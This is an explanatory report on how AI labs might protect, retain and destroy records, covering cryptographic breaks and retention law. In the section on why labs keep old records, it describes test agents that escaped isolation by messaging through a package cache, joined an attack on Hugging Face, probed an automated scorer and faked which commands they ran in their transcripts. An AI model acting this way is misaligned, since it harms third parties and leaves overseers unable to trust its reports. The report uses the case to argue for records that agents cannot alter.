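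None of this is a reason to keep RSA or elliptic curves, since a quantum computer could break them with far fewer operations. The group recommends continuing to move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the US government revealed a separate set of discoveries. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies endorsed the government's advice.

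In a short statement on 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's confidence appears to concern the published lattice papers, not the private disclosures.

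Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses "have always existed". They also said the discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

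The two companies also promised to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to move critical systems sooner. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop similar attacks.

| Question | What the companies and agencies have said | What they have withheld |
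|---|---|---|
| What is affected? | Some cryptography in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the methods and the key sizes |
| What kind of weakness is it? | A weakness in the mathematics | The method of attack and the type of computer it needs |
| How serious is it? | No immediate and widespread threat | The cost of an attack in time, memory and money |
| Who found it? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, with unreleased models | The exact dates and how they used the models |
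| What should owners do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography quickly | How long the older methods will remain safe |

As of 5 December, neither the companies nor the agencies had named an affected method. Several well-known specialists have published guesses, but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed any of them. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

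Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the attacks work, what resources they require, or whether the two companies found the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published anything like the zero-knowledge proof that Google's researchers offered when they withheld their quantum circuit. Outsiders also cannot tell whether researchers in another country have already made the same discovery.

The agencies' reassurance rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. An attack that cost several million dollars per key would not be widespread, because few could afford it and they would save it for valuable targets. A state might consider a leading AI lab's recorded traffic worth the price. Nothing in the statements suggests that such an attack exists, but they do not rule it out.

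### Alarm and reassurance

The companies' actions are the best public evidence that the weaknesses are serious. An AI company may gain from making its models look powerful, but Anthropic and OpenAI also admitted that their own systems need urgent work and brought it forward by years. They also had confirmation from the US government. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, wrote "Yes, it's a big deal" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who had no inside information, said in an interview that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

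Two companies separately used their models to find weaknesses within a few months, which is also worrying because a foreign laboratory with a similar model may be able to do the same. It now knows that there are weaknesses to find. A spy could also steal the findings from either company, and neither is thought to be well protected against state hackers.

However, the experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. A weakness can also be important to mathematicians without being useful to attackers. For example, it might reduce the work of breaking a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁰, a factor of more than 250,000,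 and still leave the key out of reach. The November rumours ended in a result with no practical effect, which is a reason not to assume the worst from a vague announcement.

Green sees the timing as fortunate for defenders. In July, before the December statements, he argued that AI was becoming good at attacking cryptography just as the world was replacing its old public-key methods. Organisations already have new standards and migration plans, and researchers can use AI to test the candidates before everyone depends on them. HAWK's weakness, for example, was discovered before anyone had deployed it. If the same attacks had appeared in 2010, defenders would have had no post-quantum standards to move to.

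His argument is persuasive for information that nobody has sent yet, but much less so for data that someone recorded in 2024, because changing the encryption in 2027 does not change the copy already taken. Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that data adversaries had already stolen was "on an even tighter clock than before". That would be true only if the undisclosed weaknesses lead to a usable attack, and the data's owner has no way to find out whether they do.

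### What a break would do to recorded traffic

If someone finds a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers, anyone holding a recording that relies on the broken method can read it as soon as they learn how to use the attack. Suppose a collector recorded a lab's upload in January 2027, and the owner expected it to stay secret until a quantum computer arrived in 2038. If a mathematician publishes an efficient attack in 2030, the collector can read the upload eight years earlier than the owner expected. If the collector's own researchers find the attack and keep it secret, the owner may never know.

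An attack of this kind could also expose far more sessions than an early quantum computer, which might open only thousands a year. If the attack took an hour on one processor core, like the one on SIKE, anyone who rented 10,000 cores could open 240,000 sessions a day. Criminals could afford that as easily as states. If the attack needed more computing, the collector would have to choose which sessions to open, and would probably start with the lab's most sensitive ones.

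Stolen disks and backups that use only symmetric keys would stay unreadable. Traffic that uses ML-KEM would stay secret despite the weaknesses reported in December, if the companies are right, but a future discovery about lattices could expose it.

An owner cannot forecast a mathematical discovery in the way that experts forecast hardware, but the historical record gives a crude starting point. Nobody has publicly broken RSA with keys of adequate length on ordinary computers in the 49 years since 1977. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that a record of n years without a failure will continue for another k years at

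(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

For RSA, this gives a 50/60 chance that nobody finds a mathematical break in the next ten years, and so about a 17% chance that somebody does. The earlier estimate for a quantum computer able to break RSA by 2036 was roughly 20–50%. If the two events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 33–58%.

The rule treats every year alike, so it does not account for AI. It also counts only breaks that have become public. In early July 2022, the rule would have given SIKE, then eleven years old, only an 8% chance of failing within a year. The December statements are another reason to treat 17% as too low for the older methods, but they do not contain enough information to calculate a better figure.

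## Combining the two estimates for a given record

The owner of a record must combine the estimate of how long it needs to stay secret with the estimate of when its encryption might fail. Michele Mosca, who co-writes the yearly survey of quantum experts, is known for a rule that does this with one step of addition.

### Mosca's inequality

Suppose an organisation needs Y years to replace its old encryption. Until it finishes, it keeps sending records under that encryption, so the last of them leaves Y years from now. If that record must stay secret for X years, its secrecy period ends X + Y years from now. Let Z be the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. The record is exposed if

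X + Y > Z

and it stays exposed for X + Y − Z years. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, concluded that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time have to migrate sooner than others.

For a record sent today, Y is zero, so the inequality compares the record's secrecy period with the protection period of a copy captured in transit. If Y is larger than Z, the organisation will still be using the old encryption after somebody can break it. An eavesdropper can then read new records almost as soon as they are sent, however short their secrecy periods.

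Bouke uses the same reasoning to calculate a deadline by subtracting the secrecy period from the date of the break. If the break comes at the end of 2035, a record that needs five years of secrecy should not be sent under the old encryption after 2030. For a record that needs 25 years, the deadline passed at the end of 2010.

The US government has a matching rule that does not depend on quantum computers. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57) gives each algorithm a security lifetime and advises against using it for data that must stay secret beyond that lifetime. In its example, the lifetime ends on 31 December 2030, so after 31 December 2026 nobody should use the algorithm to protect data that must stay secret for four years. The 2025 draft revision keeps the rule and adds that newly discovered weaknesses can end an algorithm's lifetime early. NIST's end dates are administrative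 decisions, though, and the encryption may fail well before or after them.

### Two records sent in December 2026

Suppose a lab will finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in mid-2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. In December 2026 it sends two records to an outside evaluator, still using the old key exchange. One is an evaluation question that the lab will retire in mid-2028, so X is 1.5 years. The other is a transcript containing some of the steps for making a disease more dangerous. The lab thinks the transcript must stay secret for 25 years, a little less than the 30-year minimum suggested for usable instructions.

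If the break comes at the end of 2035, Z is nine years. The question is safe because the lab will have retired it seven and a half years earlier. The transcript must stay secret until December 2051, so it is exposed for 16 years. A similar transcript sent on the last day before the lab finishes migrating would be exposed for 16.5 years.

The exact date of the break hardly matters here, because any date between mid-2028 and December 2051 leaves the question safe and the transcript exposed. The length of the migration could matter more. If the lab took ten years to migrate, a question sent at the end would need to stay secret until mid-2038, and the eavesdropper could read it immediately.

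Blanco-Romero and colleagues object that this kind of rule treats data as either vulnerable or not. If the owner picks an early date, the rule gives the same answer for a record that is almost certain to become readable as for one with a 10% chance of becoming readable.

### A yearly chance instead of a date

Suppose instead that each year there is a chance p that someone breaks the encryption, provided nobody has done so before. The encryption survives one year with probability 1 − p and X years with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself X times. The chance that a record becomes exposed during its secrecy period is therefore

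1 − (1 − p)^X

At 5% a year, this gives about 7% for the question and 72% for the transcript. At 10%, it gives about 15% and 93%. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured p.

A constant p is also unrealistic, because a break next year is much less likely than a break in, say, 2038. Animesh Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted a rising curve to the latest expert survey. In his formula, the chance of a break within t years is

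1 − e^(−(t/a)^b)

where a sets how soon the break is likely and b sets how fast the yearly chance rises. If b were 1, the yearly chance would stay constant. The survey's higher averages give a = 13.18 and b = 1.43, and its lower averages give a = 17.90 and b = 1.91. With the lower averages, the yearly chance nearly doubles each time the elapsed time doubles.

With this curve, the question's chance of exposure falls to about 1–4%, while the transcript's rises to 85–92%. The transcript's figure is less certain, because the survey averages cover only 15 years and beyond that the curve is an extrapolation. *Quantum Horizon*'s more cautious forecast would put the transcript's chance at roughly 60%.

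Shaw's curve covers only the risk from quantum computers. Laplace's rule, applied to RSA's 49 years without a public break, gives a 3% chance of a mathematical break within 1.5 years and a 33% chance within 25. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of exposure is about 4–7% for the question and 90–95% for the transcript. The mathematical risk makes little difference to the transcript, which a quantum computer will probably expose anyway, but it accounts for a large part of the question's small total.

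| Assumption about the break | Evaluation question (1.5 years) | Biology transcript (25 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, at the end of 2035 | Safe | Exposed for 16 years |
| 5% chance every year | 7% | 72% |
| 10% chance every year | 15% | 93% |
| Rising chance, quantum computer only | 1–4% | 85–92% |
| Rising chance, with a mathematical break added | 4–7% | 90–95% |

By the same arithmetic, one migration deadline cannot suit every kind of record. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, took NIST's 2035 deadline and allowed three more years for migration. It estimated the chance of exposure at about 18% for data with a five-year life and 83% for data with a 30-year life. Its forecast is much more cautious than the expert survey, so these percentages deserve little weight. But long-lived data would have a higher chance of exposure under any forecast that leaves a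 real chance of a break after 2035.

### Captured and chosen

A break harms the lab only if someone has a copy of the record and decides to decrypt it. The chance that someone reads the record in time is therefore a product:

chance of a break × chance of capture × chance that the collector chooses it

*A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat* (Rufino, Marcelino and Garcia, 2026) explains why such factors should be multiplied, although many security scores add them. A machine that uses RSA but has no outside connection might get 90 out of 100 for weak encryption and zero for reachability, for an average of 45. Its real risk from recorded traffic is zero, because nobody can record any. The paper does not measure any of its factors, so it supports multiplying them but not any particular result.

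The lab should estimate each factor assuming that the earlier steps have happened. It should therefore ask how likely a collector is to choose the record once that collector has recorded the lab's traffic. Using the average for all internet traffic would make the risk look thousands of times too small.

The collector may have to choose which sessions to decrypt because early quantum computers could be slow. Blanco-Romero and colleagues expect breaking each key exchange to take hours or days, although Google's researchers more recently estimated about 20 minutes for an elliptic curve. Suppose the collector has stored a million of the lab's sessions, gets one machine at the end of 2035 and runs it only on these sessions, in random order. The table shows the chance that the collector decrypts the session containing the transcript before December 2051.

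| Time per key exchange | Sessions opened per year | Chance of opening the transcript in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 26,280 | 42% |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 14% |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.6% |

A competent collector would not go in random order. If the visible destinations and sizes let him narrow the million down to 50,000, the one-hour machine would take less than six years to open them all. But the collector may have other targets, and the machine may arrive much later than 2035, which would leave him less time.

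Suppose the lab guesses that there is a 50% chance someone recorded its uploads in December 2026, and that such a collector would have a 40% chance of choosing the transcript and a 5% chance of choosing the evaluation question. Given the rising chance of a quantum break, the transcript has a 17–18% chance of being read in time, and the evaluation question has a chance of at most about one in 900.

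A thief might also steal the record some other way before a quantum computer breaks its encryption. Shaw's method allows for this by counting only breaks that come before an ordinary theft. If thieves had a constant 5% yearly chance of stealing the transcript from the lab or the evaluator, the chance that a quantum break comes first within the 25 years would fall from 85–92% to about 46–58%. The transcript would be at greater risk overall, but better encryption on the upload would prevent less of the harm.

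### How much one key opens

The collector's progress also depends on how much traffic he can read with each key he breaks. If an old server still uses static RSA, breaking its one long-term key could expose years of traffic, even if a machine needed seven months to do it.

Breaking one TLS 1.3 key exchange usually exposes only one session, but that session can contain many records. If a program keeps a connection open all day and uploads 10,000 transcripts through it, they all depend on the same key exchange. TLS 1.3 can change its session keys during the connection, but it calculates each new key from the previous one, so somebody who has the first can work out the rest.

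SSH can run a completely new key exchange in the middle of a connection. Blanco-Romero and colleagues set it to do this as often as their tests allowed, and a five-megabyte transfer used 37 exchanges. A machine that took an hour to break each exchange would need about a day and a half to read the whole transfer. The extra exchanges made the recording only 2.1% larger. Repeating the exchange helps much less if the collector wants only a password from the first few kilobytes, because breaking one exchange reveals it.

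A short session can be the most valuable if it contains a key. Suppose an engineer once sent the AES key for a backup over a recorded connection. A collector who also has a copy of the backup can open all of it after breaking a single key exchange, even though he could never have broken AES. NIST warns that keys sent in encrypted form may count as compromised once someone breaks the algorithm that protected them. So the lab should base the chance of selection on everything a session could unlock, not only on the record it is worried about.

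### What the doubts leave standing

The secrecy period is a judgement, and NIST observes that data has often stayed sensitive well beyond the time its owners expected. Underestimating the period matters most for records with short periods. If the lab decides to reuse the evaluation question, so that it needs five years of secrecy instead of 1.5, the chance of a quantum break in that time rises from 1–4% to 8–22%. If the transcript needs 40 years instead of 25, the chance rises only from 85–92% to 99%.

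The value and amount of the data may also add more uncertainty than the date of the break. Shaw applied his method to four public software systems, including a national identity platform and a medical-record system, and varied the inputs to see which mattered. The value of the data and the amount of new data each year explained 73–91% of the uncertainty in the estimated quantum losses, and the arrival date of the quantum computer explained 3–17%. His inputs were assumptions based on public documents, and he had no real losses to compare with his results, so the exact shares may not apply to a lab. But they suggest a lab would learn more from finding out what it sends over each link than from another forecast of when a quantum computer will arrive.

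The lab cannot check its guess about the chance of capture. NIST assumes that somebody has collected any ciphertext outsiders could reach, which sets that chance to 100%. In the example, this doubles the transcript's chance of being read to 34–37%.

If a mathematical break allowed decryption with little computation, the collector could open everything he has stored, and the chance of a given record being selected would no longer affect the calculation. The lab should therefore not assume that a record is safe because it looks dull. This matters most for large collections such as user conversations, in which each item is unlikely to attract a collector with a slow machine.

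If capture and selection are both certain, the transcript's result is just the chance of a break, which is 85–92% instead of 17–18%. A lab should not make a decision that depends on where the true value falls in that range.

Some decisions do not depend on a precise estimate. If the transcript can wait six months, the lab should not send it under the old key exchange in December 2026 unless the chance of capture is practically zero. Waiting causes a short delay, while sending it without waiting may create a copy that the lab can never take back.

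The lab can also decide which links to migrate first without knowing how likely capture is. The question and the transcript travelled over the same link, so the chance of capture is the same for both and does not affect which is in more danger. The transcript is in more danger under every assumption in the table of break chances. Shaw's examples are consistent with this. When he added the quantum danger, registration files that must stay secret for 50 years moved from sixth to first in the identity platform's list of priorities. In a banking system whose records must stay secret for 5 to 15 years, the order did not change.

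Sending the evaluation question on schedule is also reasonable, though less certain. It would be a mistake if the question turned out to need to stay secret for much longer, or if someone found a low-compute mathematical attack before mid-2028.

The method is least useful for records that must stay secret for about five to ten years, such as a description of a rare training method. The chance that a quantum computer will break their encryption in that time ranges from 8% to 49%, depending on the secrecy period and on which survey average the owner believes. The guesses about capture and selection can easily change how these records rank against each other. Where the extra protection is cheap, the lab should treat them like the transcript.

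## Deciding what to keep, delete or replace

Deleting a transcript stops anyone from copying it later, but does not affect copies already taken. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a thief copies an archive of transcripts. If the lab keeps the archive for ten years, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the lab deletes it after two years, the chance is about 10%. Deletion also protects against people whom encryption cannot stop, such as an employee with the key.

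If a thief already has the archive, deleting the lab's copy may even do harm, because the lab can no longer look up what the archive contained or whom to warn.

### Destroying keys

Erasing a file completely can be difficult. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a July 2025 NIST draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard, explains that many drives have more memory than the user can reach. A drive that offers 900 gigabytes may contain 1,024, and old data can survive in the other 124 after the user has overwritten the 900. A lab that rents cloud storage usually cannot reach the physical drives at all.

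The lab can destroy the keys instead, which NIST calls cryptographic erase. The ciphertext remains, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. Destroying the keys takes a fraction of a second, however large the archive, and is the only kind of deletion that can protect a stolen disk or backup.

Suppose a lab stores 10,000 transcripts with envelope encryption. Each transcript has its own data key, and one key encryption key wraps them all. The lab wants to get rid of 50 transcripts. It could delete the 50 wrapped data keys from its own storage, but a thief who copied the disk has those wrapped keys too and could unwrap them if he ever obtained the key encryption key. The lab therefore has to destroy the key encryption key without losing the other 9,950 transcripts:

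1. It checks that no law, court order or investigation requires it to keep the 50 transcripts.
2. It lists every key that could open them, including any master key that protects the key encryption key, and finds every copy of each.
3. It unwraps the data keys of the other 9,950 transcripts, wraps them with a new key encryption key and checks that the files still open.
4. It erases every copy of the old key encryption key and any unwrapped copies of the 50 data keys. Cloud key services usually wait days or weeks before they erase a key, in case the customer has made a mistake.
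5. It restores an old backup on a test machine and tries to open one of the 50 transcripts. If the transcript opens, a key has survived somewhere.

The thief also loses access to the 9,950 transcripts the lab kept, unless he later steals their newly wrapped data keys and the new key encryption key.

This procedure most often goes wrong in the second step. If the lab erases a key on Monday, restoring the key service from Sunday's backup a month later brings the key back. Key services also often store the key encryption key encrypted under a master key, so an old backup containing that encrypted copy is still dangerous while the master key exists. The lab must then erase that copy or replace the master key as well.

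Destroying a key also doesn't affect copies that never depended on it. A contractor who labelled 200 transcripts may have them encrypted under his own key, and an engineer may have exported a few dozen to a spreadsheet. The lab can require contractors to delete their copies and confirm it in writing, but it can rarely check that they did. A model trained on the transcripts may also have memorised parts of them.

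Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on key destruction if the drive held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, since unencrypted remnants may survive. They are also wary of the method when keys have been backed up or deposited with a third party, unless the owner is very confident about where every copy went. According to NIST (2025), the final version of their guidance, published in September 2025, clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. A lab that uses a cloud provider's key service should read that part before relying on key destruction.

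### Why a lab may need its old records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reconstructed the events mainly from more than 70,000 saved messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

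The agents had left their messages by creating folders in the cache of a program that distributes software packages, and a routine clean-up might have emptied that cache. The events under investigation ended on 13 July and the investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, so a rule that deleted all agent records after 14 days would have left them none to study. The first transcripts they received had gaps, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set when they returned in mid-August. A 30-day rule would have erased that set by then, unless somebody had suspended it.

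The transcripts also suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A network traffic log would have recorded the attack but probably not the reason for it.

But some of the records were false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command, though only on a small scale. A lab should therefore save such records on a system that its agents cannot change.

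Transcripts alone may not be enough to explain the misbehaviour. METR has since called for investigations that also establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations could take weeks or months, and the lab would need to keep its training records and safeguard settings for at least that long.

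Labs also have reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Storage is cheap, so the main difficulty is keeping the weights secure, especially if they contain memorised private data.

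### What the law requires

The best-known retention rule in the EU AI Act, *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation, quality-management documents and official approvals for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The rule applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A developer that offers only a general-purpose model may have no high-risk system. Even if it does, the article does not require it to keep every transcript.

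General-purpose models have their own code of practice, published in July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, and reports on serious incidents for at least five. Both duties come from the safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models. The documentation duties in ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* apply more widely.

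California's SB 53 has a narrower rule, summarised in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. To protect trade secrets or security, a developer may redact parts of the safety documents it publishes, but it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to retain detailed test results and to keep a complete copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment replacing the whole text on 27 March 2026. The new text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops both requirements from its transparency rules and has the same five-year rule for redacted information as California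 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). A lab that relied on a summary from January 2026 would therefore keep a lot of test data that Section 1421 no longer requires it to keep.

The five-year rule may be hard to enforce because the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, does not list deleting the unredacted version too early as a violation. The amendment allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

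Courts can also suspend a lab's deletion rules. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright case The New York Times v. OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them. The newspaper wanted the outputs as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles, and OpenAI objected that keeping them conflicted with its promises to users. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those already saved. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

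The order did not cover business customers under agreements that OpenAI would store none of their data. A lab cannot promise users that it will always delete data on schedule, because an order like this one could prevent it, but it can avoid storing some data in the first place. It also cannot keep everything to be safe, because European data-protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

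### Confidentiality and accountability

A lab that deletes its old safety discussions protects the employees who wrote them, but also destroys possible evidence against itself. Outsiders usually cannot tell which it intended. People harmed by an AI system cannot see the lab's files, so they depend on somebody being able to read them later. But a thief could steal any file the lab keeps for them. A user who described her illness to a chatbot did not agree to have the conversation stored for decades as potential evidence, and employees may write less candidly if they know their messages will be kept.

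One compromise is to let a few trusted people read the full records and publish less. Wijk and colleagues saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their public report and limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report had over a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others in the public one and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. This lets readers see roughly where information is missing and how much it matters.

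This arrangement still depended on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and thought legislators should consider requiring it after serious incidents.

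Under New York's amended act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request. This holds the developer to account without publishing its weaknesses, but it creates another copy in a government office, which may pass it to other agencies. A bill published by the New York State Senate in May 2026 would require large developers to keep outside safety auditors' reports for five years and let officials inspect unredacted versions. Inspecting them at the lab would avoid creating another copy.

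Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who can read a record, but it is often a weak reason to destroy one. It best justifies destroying user conversations, since an investigator would learn nothing from most of them about how the lab behaved. It is the weakest reason to destroy records of decisions about releasing a model, because the people who want those records destroyed may be the ones they would embarrass, and those people should not decide when to delete them.

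### Ways to keep less

A lab can sometimes keep a cryptographic hash of a record instead of the record itself. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same number.

Suppose a lab has 1,300 transcripts from an incident. It hashes each one, puts the 1,300 hashes in a list, hashes the list and publishes the result. Five years later it can show an investigator one transcript and the list. If the transcript's hash is in the list and the list's hash matches the published one, the transcript has not changed since the lab published the hash, and the investigator has learned nothing about the contents of the other 1,299.

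A hash cannot replace the contents, though. Once the lab deletes a transcript, the hash is useful only for checking whether someone else's copy is genuine. A match also proves only that the file has not changed since the lab hashed it, so if an agent falsified the transcript before then, the hash will match the false version.

Hashes can also reveal short records. A thief who has the hash of a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possibilities on a graphics card in seconds and see which one matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping that number secret. When the lab deletes the record, it should delete the random number too, unless it expects to need it to check somebody else's copy.

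Redaction keeps more of the content. After an incident, the lab might replace employees' names with codes and lock the list of codes away separately. The rest of the text may still identify people, as with whistleblower reports. A lab that redacts a published report also still has a full version to protect, for at least five years under the California and New York laws.

Records that people rarely need can go into an offline archive, such as encrypted tapes in a vault. An intruder on the lab's network cannot reach them, but an employee with access to the vault can, and searching them is slow. The lab should wait until any investigation is over before moving records there.

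Giving each class of record its own keys makes later deletion much easier. A lab with six classes that used one key encryption key per class per year would have 60 such keys after ten years. It could destroy the key for the user conversations of 2027 without affecting that year's incident reports. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a similar method for a drive shared by several customers, where the owner erases one customer's key and leaves the others' data readable. They prefer to erase the whole drive where possible, because some data may be outside the area the key protects.

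Finally, each class should have a review date. A lab could have an outside panel read its release decisions after ten years and publish them unless it finds they could still hurt someone. Employees would then know from the start who might read what they write and when.

### Secrets that can be made worthless

Someone may already have copied the lab's traffic or backups. The lab cannot get these copies back, but it can make some of the secrets in them useless, including passwords, the keys that prove a machine's identity, test questions, and reports on software flaws that can still be fixed.

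Before replacing exposed credentials, the lab should repair the connection or system that exposed them. If an administrator sends a new password over the same recorded connection with the old key exchange, an eavesdropper who later breaks the encryption will get the new password too.

The lab should then replace the secrets that give access to the most data, such as administrators' passwords, signing keys and the long-lived codes that programs use to log in. It should cancel the old ones and check that they no longer work. On the same day, it should send its reports on unfixed software flaws to the people who maintain the software, since repairs can take months. Test questions can wait until the next important evaluation, when the lab can write new ones and give a model both sets. If the model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, it may have trained on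 the old ones.

Changing a decryption key protects less than changing a password, because the old key still opens the thief's copy of the data. If a backup is stolen, the lab therefore has to replace the secrets inside it, as LastPass customers had to.

The lab can make these decisions without forecasting when the encryption will fail. Changing a password takes little effort, so the lab should do it even if it thinks the recording will probably stay unreadable until 2040.

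### Secrets that cannot be replaced

A lab cannot replace a leaked medical history or take back knowledge of how to make a disease more dangerous. If such records were on a stolen disk or backup, the lab should start by re-encrypting whatever it still needs under new keys, including a list of the people mentioned, and then destroy the old keys, since the thief may not have found them yet. Destroying keys cannot help if someone recorded the data during an upload, so in that case the lab should start by stopping further captures.

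The lab should then warn the people who are in the most danger and can act on the warning. A whistleblower might want to hire a lawyer, or to come forward before someone else reveals her name. Millions of chatbot users could do very little about the possibility that somebody might read their conversations in 2040, so writing to each of them would probably worry them more than it would protect them. But the law may require the lab to notify them anyway. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that in some jurisdictions, losing control of sensitive information counts as a data breach even if nobody has disclosed it.

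If the transcript contains hazardous knowledge, the lab should tell the responsible health or security officials what it describes. If the encryption holds for another ten years, they can use that time to prepare a remedy. An estimate of the protection period suggests how long they have.

Exposing private discussions would mainly harm the people who wrote them and the lab's reputation. The lab can tell its staff what was captured. If the discussions concern a decision the lab will eventually have to defend, it can publish its own account before they are exposed. That account should not quote employees without their consent.

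Deleting the lab's remaining copies should come last. It prevents further thefts, but the lab may need those copies to work out whom to warn and what to tell them.

### A sample schedule

Quillmere is a fictional lab that sells a chatbot in the United States and Europe. It is large enough for the California and New York laws to apply and has signed the European code of practice. It sells no high-risk systems, so the ten-year rule in Article 18 does not apply. It doesn't train its models on user conversations.

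| Record | What Quillmere keeps | What happens next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Chats the user has chosen to save, under a separate key for each user; all others for 30 days | It destroys the user's key when she closes her account | They could hurt her or her family for up to 90 years, and the lab rarely needs old chats |
| Agent transcripts and logs | Everything for one year, including caches, training settings and safeguard settings | It keeps records of incidents for ten years, with names replaced by codes, and deletes the rest | Investigators may arrive weeks after an incident and need months; the code requires ten years for safety records |
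| Biology transcripts with usable instructions | The full text offline for up to one year; passages redacted from published reports for five years; scores, a redacted summary and a hash for ten years | It destroys the keys to the full text once outside reviewers have confirmed the results | The instructions may stay dangerous for good, but outsiders need some way to check the results |
| Release decisions and safety discussions | The full record offline for ten years | An outside panel decides whether to publish, keep or delete it | The managers it might embarrass should not control it |
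| Weights of released models | One offline copy for as long as the company exists | It deletes other copies when it withdraws the model, and reviews the security of the last copy every five years | Nobody can recreate the exact model, and researchers may need to test it again |

The entry for biology transcripts is the hardest to defend. If a later scientist suspects the reviewers overlooked something, she won't be able to check from the summary or the hash. The code's ten-year rule for detailed safety records might also cover the full text, so Quillmere would need legal advice before destroying it. If it had to keep the text, it could store one copy offline and allow access only when two people approve.

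Any incident, lawsuit or official inquiry suspends deletion of the records concerned. Suppose an agent attacks another company on 3 March 2027, and Quillmere notices on 20 March. If Quillmere stops all deletion that day, it will still have a full year of agent logs and every chat since 18 February, except those locked because a user closed their account. A lawyer and somebody outside the team that built the agent then decide which records matter, and Quillmere resumes deleting the rest. Its privacy policy has to mention this exception, or its 30-day promise to users would be false.

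## Protecting data in transit and in storage for decades

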